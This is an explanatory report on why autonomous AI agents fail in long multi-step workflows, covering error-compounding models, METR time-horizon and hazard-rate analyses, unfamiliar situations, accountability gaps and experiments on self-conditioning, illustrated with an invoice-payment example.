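# Why autonomous AI agents still fail in extended multi-step workflows: error compounding, out-of-distribution situations and accountability gaps

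## What AI agents do in long workflows and how their failures are explained

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a software tool and reads the result, until it judges the task finished. Companies use agents to write and test software, query databases, answer customers and process documents. Much of this work is done in workflows, which are chains of actions toward one result in which later actions depend on earlier ones. Agents fail more often in long workflows than in short ones, and few organisations let an agent run a core business function, such as paying suppliers, without human supervision. People offer three explanations: small errors compound over many steps, agents fail in situations unlike anything in their training, and agents cannot be held accountable for their mistakes, so a person has to stay in charge.

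November 2026 measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a human expert about a week (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). But they don't do so dependably. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two strongest on its own index, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

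### The loop, followed through one invoice

A language model alone retains nothing between calls. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore defines an agent as a model joined to a persistent scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. In each turn, the scaffold assembles the context, the text the model will read, from the instructions and the record of earlier actions and their results. The model then names an action, and the scaffold executes it and adds the result to the record. The task ends when the model replies without naming an action. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes this loop for robots and notes that coding agents use the same one.

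Suppose a company ordered 2,000 boxes at $9.20 each. The warehouse received all of them but sent 200 back damaged, and the supplier now emails an invoice for the full $18,400. The company's agent can use the mailbox, the purchasing database and the payment system, and its instructions are to pay what the company owes. A sound run might go like this:

1. Open the email and read the invoice: 2,000 boxes, $18,400, an order number.
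2. Look up the order: 2,000 boxes at $9.20.
3. Look up the deliveries, leaving out returned goods: 1,800 boxes.
4. Search past payments for the same invoice number: none.
5. Work out the debt: 1,800 × $9.20 = $16,560.
6. Enter a payment of $16,560.
7. Read the payment back to confirm the amount.
8. Email the supplier to ask for a credit note for the other $1,840.
9. Mark the invoice as settled.

Each line is a step, meaning one action and its result, and the full record of the nine steps is a trajectory. The agent observes, plans and updates within these steps. At the delivery lookup, for example, it reads the order quantity already in its context, plans to compare it with the goods the company kept, runs a query, and from then on treats 1,800 as a fact.

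The scaffold matters here as much as the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, found one scaffold that gives the model no tools and another that gives it 35. Some scaffolds pass the model its whole history, while others condense it. In the invoice case, a scaffold that condenses the history too much might drop the order quantity before the comparison. One that holds every payment above $10,000 for a manager to review would give the manager a chance to catch a wrong amount. If an experiment compares agents that differ in both model and scaffold, its results cannot show which of the two made the difference.

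### What counts as long

Researchers who measure workflows in steps count those steps differently. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) counts a passage of reasoning or a final answer as a step, as well as the use of a tool. The count also depends on the agent, since an inefficient one takes more steps to do the same job. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, avoid this second problem by counting the fewest effective actions that would complete the task. By their count, finding and buying a pair of headphones online requires at least eight effective actions, however many a particular agent takes.

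METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which its estimated chance of success is at a stated level, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work rather than the agent's speed. The agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

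METR also doesn't count work as a long task if people could divide it among themselves. A thousand separate one-hour problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, clearing a thousand unrelated invoices is a short task repeated many times, while tracing a discrepancy through a year of accounts is a long task because each correction changes the next balance.

METR does not report a 99% time horizon because that would take many more tasks, and very short ones, yet a finance department would presumably want reliability nearer 99% than 50%. The time a task takes a human is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

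### How a wrong early step reaches later ones

Suppose the agent's delivery query leaves out the filter for returned goods and returns 2,000 boxes. The agent calculates a debt of $18,400, enters the payment, reads it back, finds the amounts agree, sees no reason to write to the supplier and marks the invoice as settled. The company has overpaid by $1,840, and its records show nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a similar error in database work, where an early table omits the filter that removes deleted records, later analyses all reuse the table, and every total comes out too high.

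The faulty run has eight steps because the email to the supplier is missing. Seven of them are sound given the information the agent had, which is a step accuracy (the share of single steps carried out correctly) of about 88%. But four are wrong if the standard is what the company actually owed: the query, the sum, the payment and the closing of the invoice. Published step accuracies depend on which of these standards the researchers chose. The task success rate, the share of attempts in which the whole task ends correctly, avoids this ambiguity because the attempt failed by either standard. It also reflects the effect on a business more directly, since an agent that handles 2,000 invoices a month with a 95% success rate gets 100 of them wrong.

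The confirmation step did not help, because it compared the payment with the agent's own mistaken sum. A check can catch an error only if it uses information that the error has not affected, such as the warehouse's return slip. Every result that comes back to the agent in the loop could provide such a check by contradicting an earlier belief, but experiments have to measure how often agents use these chances. Wang and colleagues argue that even a small error rate per step compounds across dependent steps until agents that are reliable on short tasks fail almost systematically on long ones. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both 2025 models and well behind the best of late 2026.

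### Slips and surprises

The missing filter is a slip, because the agent has the skill and would probably write the query correctly on another attempt. Other failures start with a change in the agent's surroundings. If the database team renames the column for goods kept after returns, the old query fails with an error message, and a capable agent looks up the new name and carries on. It is worse if the team also reuses the old name for goods that arrived before returns, because the query then runs and returns 2,000 with no sign of a problem. Wang and colleagues list both outcomes, invalid queries and silently incorrect results, for agents that rely on an outdated picture of a database.

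A supplier merger is harder still. When a larger firm buys the box maker, the next invoice arrives under a new name with a new bank account. A common kind of payment fraud looks the same, and the agent can't tell the two apart from the mailbox or the database. A clerk would call the supplier on the old number, but an agent without a phone would have to recognise that it can't decide and then stop.

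Whether an agent can handle such an event may depend on its training distribution, meaning the situations covered in the model's training and how often each appeared. A situation unlike any of these is out-of-distribution. According to *SERA* (2026), much of the training data for coding agents consists of trajectories, which developers generate synthetically or through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model has very likely been trained on text about company mergers but may never have been trained to pay an invoice during one. Outsiders can seldom check,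 because the leading developers do not publish their full training data.

Running an agent on the same task several times gives a rough way to distinguish random slips from deeper problems. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5, a model from August 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips would produce mostly mixed results. The tasks it always failed suggest that they required something the agent could not do, although this pattern doesn't show whether the cause was lack of skill or unfamiliarity. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, reached a compatible view after using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. He wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model's unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or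 hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression, and he was not testing long workflows in particular.

### Who answers for the payment

Once the $18,400 has left the account, someone has to recover the excess, explain to the finance director why it went out and change whatever allowed it. These tasks are part of accountability, the duty to explain a decision, put it right and take the consequences. Liability is narrower, a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. The two don't always occur together. An insurer may cover the loss even though nobody at the company can explain why the agent paid. An accounts manager may have to justify herself to the board, and lose a promotion over the payment, without legally owing anyone money.

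An agent can help account for a failure. Its trajectory shows the faulty query, and it can draft the letter asking for the money back. But it can't repay the money or lose a job, so people and companies bear the consequences. Which of them is liable depends on statutes, contracts and courts. The main candidates are the developer, which builds the model or agent, and the deployer, which puts it into use. If the developer blames the deployer's instructions and the deployer blames the model, there may be an accountability gap, meaning that whoever lost the money can't readily hold anyone responsible.

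The way companies talk about failures can widen the accountability gap. In *「超知能」近づく？* (2026) ("Is 'superintelligence' near?"), Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argue that the phrase "runaway model" shifts responsibility from the company to its product. They attribute the recent hacking incidents they discuss to poor security.

Many organisations keep a human checkpoint, where a person must review or approve the agent's work before the agent continues. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays an example from Anthropic in which its model Claude diagnoses, repairs and tests a broken pipeline, then asks an engineer whether to deploy the fix. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people at the company still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Neither account makes clear why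 a person makes these decisions. The company may doubt the agent's work, or it may want somebody who can answer for it.

### Three claims that evidence could refute

According to the error-compounding explanation, agents succeed less often as a task gains dependent steps, even when no single step gets harder, because later steps build on earlier mistakes. This explanation would be wrong if success rates held steady when experimenters added steps of equal difficulty, or if agents usually corrected their own mistakes before the end of the task. It would be much weaker if failures clustered at one hard step, regardless of how many easy steps surrounded it.

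If unfamiliar situations cause failures, an agent should fail more often in a workflow that contains something absent from its training than in an equally long one that doesn't, and repeated attempts should fail in the same place. Equal success in both would refute this explanation. Success does vary widely between kinds of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (the running of finished models). Unfamiliarity is only one possible cause of this gap, since the coding tasks may also have been longer or harder for other reasons.

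These two claims are difficult to separate. A 200-step workflow has more opportunities for surprises than a ten-step one, so a fall in success with length is consistent with both. A surprise can also start a chain of inherited errors. For example, the reused column name leads to the same $18,400 payment as the missing filter. Wang and colleagues allow for this by letting one failed trajectory have several labels. To decide between the claims, an experiment has to vary length and familiarity independently.

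Gaps in accountability can explain why a company would refuse to let an agent pay suppliers on its own, even if the agent made fewer mistakes than the staff, but not technical errors such as a missing filter in a query. If accountability is the main obstacle, we would expect companies to keep their checkpoints as agents become more accurate, and to relax them where a contract, an insurer or a statute settles who pays for mistakes. If companies drop checkpoints as error rates fall, without any change in the law, then reliability was the main obstacle.

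Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Mathematical models show what follows from an assumed error rate, but not whether real agents have that rate. Controlled experiments can lengthen a task or introduce a surprise while keeping everything else the same, but they usually use work much simpler than a finance department's. Trials of remedies, such as checking results or rolling back to an earlier state, test explanations indirectly, since a remedy for compounding errors should help only where compounding causes the failures. Benchmarks of realistic work measure how far agents get but tend not to separate the causes of failure, and case reports cover only failures that somebody noticed and made public. Statutes and court rulings establish who bears the loss from a wrong payment. Surveys and records of business practice are needed to show whether that affects how much freedom companies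 give their agents.

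## Mathematical models of how errors add up over many steps

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and any single mistake ruins the result, it gets through two steps with probability p × p and through n steps with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per step, a nine-step task like the invoice run comes out right about 91% of the time (0.99^9), but a 100-step task comes out right only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). The longer task fails more often because the agent has more chances to make a mistake, even though each step is no harder.

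The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent and equally accurate, so the agent's chance of getting step 60 right is the same whatever happened before it, and that the agent never recovers from an error. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this reasoning in March 2023 in slides for a New York University debate, under the heading "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and reads what it has written before choosing the next. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is p^n with p = 1 − e. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) cites those slides as the precedent for both assumptions. In slides for a later talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable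 (without a major redesign)". He repeated in September 2025 that such models are doomed, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the algebra is correct, so any dispute has to be about the assumptions. The assumption that errors are independent has a large effect on the result. For example, an agent might make no mistakes in nine attempts out of ten but have a 10% chance of getting each step wrong in the tenth, perhaps because it misread the instructions. Its average step accuracy is still 99%, but it completes 100-step tasks about 90% of the time, instead of the 37% expected with independent errors, because nearly all its errors occur in attempts that would have failed anyway. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a related objection to LeCun,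 arguing that the formula is tight only if errors are independent, which is unlikely for a language model that keeps referring back to its own output.

### How far a given accuracy reaches

Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around to ask how long a task can be before success falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so the horizon is

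H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a 50% success rate and 99% per-step accuracy, H is 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, H is about 693 steps.

| Step accuracy | Success over 100 steps | 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | less than 1 step |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

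LeCun's pessimistic argument keeps per-step accuracy fixed and lengthens the task, so the chance of success falls towards zero at any accuracy below 100%. Sinha and colleagues instead keep the success rate fixed and calculate how much longer tasks can get as accuracy improves. Near 100% accuracy, the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success (its 50% horizon) is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times longer, but the gain of less than one percentage point on a single-step test could easily be mistaken for stagnation. Horizons of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps require accuracies of about 91.7%, 95.8%, 97.9% and 98.9%, so each doubling requires about half the accuracy gain of the one before.

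Both readings are correct. Which one matters in practice depends on whether developers cut error rates faster than users lengthen tasks, and on how much reliability users need. Sinha and colleagues suggest that horizon length may track economic value, since employers often pay people for their time. That seems right when a failed attempt has minor consequences and somebody notices it. But a finance department that wants 99% success on 100-step tasks needs a step accuracy of 99.99%, and the agent with the 693-step horizon reaches 99% success only on tasks of up to ten steps.

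### Adding recovery

If an agent is 99% accurate at each step and catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes before they do harm, about one step in 1,000 does lasting damage. With these repairs, its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%, the same as for an agent that is 99.9% accurate and repairs none of its mistakes.

This calculation ignores the extra steps that repairs take, which can also go wrong. At one mistake per 100 steps, the effect is probably small. Which errors make up the remaining tenth matters more. If the agent repairs every query that fails with an error message but never notices a query that runs and returns the wrong number, then the silent errors alone determine the horizon, and handling error messages better won't extend it. Recovery of this kind also only slows the decline, and over 1,000 steps the agent's success rate is back to 37%.

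Miranda describes a model in which an agent can recover from errors. The agent is either on track or off track, and has some chance of switching at each step. With a 1% chance of going off track and a 10% chance of getting back, the probability of being on track settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, and stays there however long the task becomes. This fits work in which mistakes have no lasting effect, such as a mathematical proof, where a proof checker rejects an invalid step and the agent can try another. A mistaken payment is different because getting back on track doesn't return the money. Whether a model with or without recovery better describes success rates at different task lengths remains an open question, which Miranda proposes testing.

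Mistakes may also cause further mistakes, because a model reads its earlier output at every turn and a wrong figure there can mislead it again. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models this with a simple recurrence. The error rate at step t equals a clean rate q, the rate when everything so far is correct, plus a fixed fraction c of the sum of all earlier error rates, which gives q × (1 + c)^(t−1). With a clean rate of 1% and c = 0.02, the error rate reaches about 7% by step 100. These values are illustrative, as the paper doesn't fit q or c to data and offers the formula as an intuition.

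In this recurrence, an agent that has made no mistakes still errs at the clean rate of 1% per step. If one mistake is enough to ruin the task, the chance of success over 100 steps therefore stays at 37%, no matter how much a mistake raises the chance of later ones. That increase lowers success only on tasks where the agent can recover from a first mistake, because it may make another error instead. Sinha and colleagues tested whether earlier errors make later ones more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning, by planting errors in models' histories.

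### A half-life for AI agents

Steps are hard to count consistently across real tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human time instead and applied the same idea to METR's data. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, the chance of failing at a given point, given no failure so far, is the hazard rate. If it is constant, the success rate on a task of length t is

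S(t) = 0.5^(t / T50),

where T50 is the agent's 50% horizon. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

This is p^n with minutes in place of steps, so the same horizon formula applies. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon, since three consecutive stretches with an 80% chance each give 0.8^3, or 51%. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each additional nine shortens the horizon by a factor of about ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of about a quarter close enough to a third, given the noise. By the same formula, the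 model's 99% horizon would have been under a minute.

Ord plotted his curve for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He ran no formal test and called the result suggestive. He argued that if the result held, it would be indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. This account is close to the error-compounding explanation.

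Two findings fit the half-life model poorly. First, human success in METR's data fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate predicts. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the graph mixed people of different ability. Second, difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, whereas a constant risk per human minute would make a 30-minute task much harder than a 2-minute one.

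### A hazard that appears to fall

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard extension of the constant-hazard model:

S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)^κ).

The scale λ determines how long an agent tends to last, and the shape κ determines how its hazard changes. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The hazard falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. He concluded that agents do not accumulate errors and get worse. An agent that gets through the early part of a task would be less likely to fail in each later part, and this would be even more true of a person. Larger models had a lower hazard overall, but Hamilton found no sign that their κ was closer to the human value.

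If this reading is correct, it counts against the error-compounding explanation, at least in the form where mistakes pile up and make later ones more likely. It also changes what a 50% horizon implies about other task lengths. A forum post, *On economics of a s i agents*, compares the two models for an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, using a κ of 0.70:

| Human time for the task | Success with constant hazard | Success with falling hazard |
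|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96.6% | 91.8% |
| 1 hour | 87.1% | 79.9% |
| 8 hours | 33.0% | 38.2% |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | 5.1% |

A falling hazard implies higher success rates on very long tasks and lower ones on short tasks than a constant hazard does. By the same formulas, the 99% horizon drops from a little over four minutes to about 43 seconds.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted Hamilton's analysis and wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone didn't persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

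The Weibull curve was not clearly better than the log-logistic curve METR uses, in which the odds of success fall as a power of task length. Hamilton found that the data favoured each curve for seven AI models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. The curves nearly coincide around a 50% success rate, where most of the information is, and separate at very high and very low rates. Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic one. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds its mechanism more plausible, but he regards horizons at 99% reliability as deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR's suite has 228.

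Hamilton also warned that task length and task difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data. This problem turned out to weaken the case for a falling hazard rate more than the choice of curve did.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

METR measures success on separate tasks of different lengths, not when an agent goes wrong within a single task. A curve drawn across those tasks can therefore show a falling hazard even if the hazard doesn't fall within any one of them.

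For example, suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The hazard within each task is constant. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 50% of the hard ones and 93% of the easy ones, or 72% on average. On eight-hour tasks, it succeeds at 0.4% of the hard ones and 57% of the easy ones, or 29% on average. If we treat these averages as the history of a single task, the agent appears to fail 28% of the time in the first hour but only 7% of the time in the ninth, given that it got that far. The failure rate falls because almost all the remaining successes by the ninth hour are on easy tasks, not because the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

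Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao turned it into a general result in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026). Zhao assumes that each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies its hazard, and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length. Under those assumptions, a Weibull curve across tasks with a shape of 0.6 could come from tasks whose own shape is any value from 0.6 upwards. The curve across tasks therefore sets a lower limit on the shape within tasks but no upper limit, so it can never rule out a hazard that rises as the agent works. METR's log-logistic curve has the same limitation, with its steepness as the lower limit.

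Zhao also simulated tasks of mixed difficulty with a constant hazard, then fitted a Weibull curve in the usual way. The estimated shape was 0.53, which would normally be read as a strongly falling hazard. Hamilton's values between 0.6 and 0.9 could therefore arise if agents' hazards really fell, but also if they were constant or rising and some tasks were harder than others of the same length. The same doubt applies to the human value of 0.37, as does Ord's earlier concern about mixing people of different ability.

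### What repeated runs add

Running an agent several times on the same task shows how much the tasks vary in difficulty. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length might have an even chance on every task, in which case two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. Or it might always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case both runs would succeed 50% of the time. Zhao reports a count by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that all of a model's runs on a task in METR's data had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent, so the tasks clearly vary widely in difficulty.

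Zhao shows how to infer the shape of the hazard from this agreement. If the hazard is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at an equally difficult task that is twice as long, since the total risk is the same. This still holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks. In the example above, the agent succeeds in 41% of single runs on four-hour tasks, and two runs both succeed 29% of the time, which is its single-run success rate on eight-hour tasks. If the hazard rises during a task, doubling the length more than doubles the risk, so the single task that matches two runs is less than twice as long; if the hazard falls, it is more than twice as long. In general, the matching task is 2^(1/k) times as long, where k is the shape within tasks.

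Zhao applied this method to METR's public data. In the main analyses, no model had a 95% confidence interval that indicated a falling hazard. Among models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the intervals indicated a rising hazard for all five in METR's older data release and nine of ten in the newer one. An anonymous paper under review, which Zhao discusses, independently reached a similar conclusion with a different method.

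However, the evidence for a rising hazard is fragile. When Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people instead of estimating the time, the result disappeared for all ten models in the newer release. Runs that METR launched together may also have shared technical problems, which would make their outcomes agree more often and look like a rising hazard. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the result remained for three of the five models that could still be tested in the newer release, and for all five in the older one. METR's public data also end with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so they don't cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

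### The prefix assumption

Even with perfect data from repeated runs, interpreting the result as a hazard within a task requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, which is that the first part of a long task is exactly as hard as a short task made up of that part alone. For example, the first hour of an eight-hour task must be as hard as a one-hour task.

Suppose an agent processes a supplier invoice on its own, then processes the same invoice as the first item in a year-end audit, with hundreds of pages of ledgers in its context. If it gets the invoice right equally often in both cases, the assumption holds. If the ledgers distract it, the assumption fails, and success falls with length because the agent is less accurate from the first step, rather than because mistakes accumulate.

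METR's data cannot settle this because each task has only one length, and METR records only whether the agent succeeded at the end. Zhao proves that when such data are compatible with the prefix assumption, no statistical method can use them to detect that the assumption is false. This is because, as long as longer tasks have lower success rates, one can draw a single curve through those rates and treat every short task as the beginning of a longer one. The curve will match the final results whatever happened during the tasks. Such data can contradict the assumption only in special cases, for example if agents do better on longer tasks.

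A k above 1 could therefore mean that agents become more likely to fail as they go on, as one would expect if errors compound. It could also mean that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents from the start, by more than their length alone would suggest. Zhao tested the prefix assumption on artificial arithmetic tasks with two open models and found that it failed for both, in a way consistent with the second explanation. It is unknown whether the assumption also fails for realistic agent tasks.

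### What the formulas leave to measurement

The p^n model predicts a 37% success rate on 100-step tasks for an agent that errs on 1% of its steps, which would support the error-compounding explanation. The same rate would result if the agent handled 99 steps perfectly but failed 63% of the time on a single unfamiliar one, which would support the explanation from unfamiliar situations. It would also result if the agent always completed 37% of the tasks and never completed the rest, because of either unfamiliar situations or a plain lack of skill. The success rate alone cannot distinguish these cases. Running each task repeatedly would reveal the third, but telling the first two apart requires a record of where each attempt went wrong.

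The formulas are more reliable for setting accuracy targets. If errors are independent and a single uncorrected one ruins the result, an agent needs 99.99% effective accuracy per step to complete 100 steps with 99% reliability, whatever model it runs on. It can reach that level by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them.

Predicting a real agent's success is much harder, because raising the per-step accuracy p to a large power magnifies any uncertainty about it. If an evaluator checks 300 steps and finds three errors, the estimated accuracy is 99% per step, with a 95% confidence interval from about 97.1% to 99.8%. Over 100 steps, that interval gives a predicted success rate between 5% and 81%. This range does not include uncertainty about whether errors are independent or whether the agent can recover from them.

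Zhao's proposal for better evidence would take fewer resources than running thousands more tasks. Benchmark designers could create short and long versions of a task that begin with the same steps, run the agent several times on each, and record whether it is still correct at a preset checkpoint. If the agent does worse on the shared opening steps in the long version, the added length has made those steps harder. If it does equally well on them but fails at a growing rate afterwards, the problem develops as the agent works.

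## Controlled experiments that make the same task longer

Researchers can test whether length itself causes failures by taking a task that a model does well, adding steps of the same kind, and recording where the mistakes occur. This works best when every step has one right answer. Sinha and colleagues used a running sum. The model gets a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the total so far and reports the new total. If the first two words are "drive" (40) and "alone" (−12), the correct totals are 40 and 28.

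The model doesn't have to plan, because each turn specifies which word to look up, and it needs no outside knowledge, because the dictionary stays in its context. The task therefore tests only execution, meaning carrying out a known plan. Sinha and colleagues gave it to seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its attempts. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would have completed those 15 turns without a mistake in 86% of attempts. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, although their accuracy on the first step was nearly the same.

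The first step is a little easier than the rest because it adds a number to zero, but accuracy kept falling well after that. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. By this standard, seven of the eight steps in the faulty invoice run were correct. Since inherited errors don't count, the falling accuracy means that the models made new mistakes more and more often.

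### Long histories and wrong histories

Accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a fabricated record of its earlier answers, with a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are right, any loss since turn 1 must come from something other than past mistakes, most likely the length of the context. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, with the length unchanged, the mistakes themselves cause the additional loss.

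Both effects appeared. Larger models handled longer tasks better, and three open models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy dropped steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues report that this self-conditioning was stronger in larger models. They suggest that language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and that after many wrong sums, the most likely continuation is another wrong sum. The experiment doesn't test this hypothesis directly.

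Two further trials fit this account. Gemma 3 12B did better when the experimenters kept only the most recent turns in its context, which removed most of its old mistakes. Dropping the older turns works for a running sum because each total depends only on the one before it. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals helped much less. The Gemma models did better at first, but the checking filled up their context, and Qwen3 models made new arithmetic errors while checking.

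However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% within 15 turns, because that figure counts only attempts with no mistakes. The fall must come from errors made when the history contained no earlier mistakes, which averaged at least 4.5% per turn. Self-conditioning matters more when an agent processes hundreds of invoices in one session, because an early mistake may lead it to get more of the later invoices wrong.

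### Whether thinking removes the effect

Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before each answer, did not show self-conditioning in this experiment. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not eliminate self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that thinking models may avoid it because reinforcement learning rewards them for correct answers rather than likely continuations, and because the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approach each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

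The result may not carry over to agents if the models are protected because they ignore their earlier answers. In a running sum, all the words remain in the context, so a model can recalculate the total without relying on its previous answer. An agent that has recorded that 2,000 boxes were kept must either rely on that figure or query the database again.

Experiments with other tasks suggest that the problem persists. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts at a problem into the context of 11 proprietary and open models and measured a 10–20% drop in performance across eight reasoning tasks. The new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. Neither outside feedback nor the model's own successful checking removed the effect. This test is harsher than a running sum because the failed attempts are at the same problem the model has to solve.

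*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested whether models resist wrong answers in the context on problems they otherwise solve reliably. Each model attempted each problem 50 times. On spatial reasoning problems, GPT-4.1's success rates with two earlier wrong answers in the context were barely correlated with its success rates without them (0.13). The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper concludes that bad context can sway even initially confident models. For Claude and Gemini, the problems that were easier without the wrong answers mostly stayed easier with them, but the correlations don't show how much accuracy either model lost.

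A planted error often does no lasting harm, though. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and let the models continue. According to an automated judge, about 28% of the continuations carried the error through to a wrong answer, 27% corrected it, and 45% reached the right answer without mentioning it. A simpler rule-based count put the share of wrong answers at 43%. On either count, more than half of the planted errors did not lead to a wrong answer, so assuming that any single mistake ruins the result is too pessimistic for this kind of reasoning.

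Whatever it does for self-conditioning, thinking greatly increased the amount of work a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. If the steps were independent, the formula p^n gives the accuracy per step that each result implies:

| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
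|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 99.94% |
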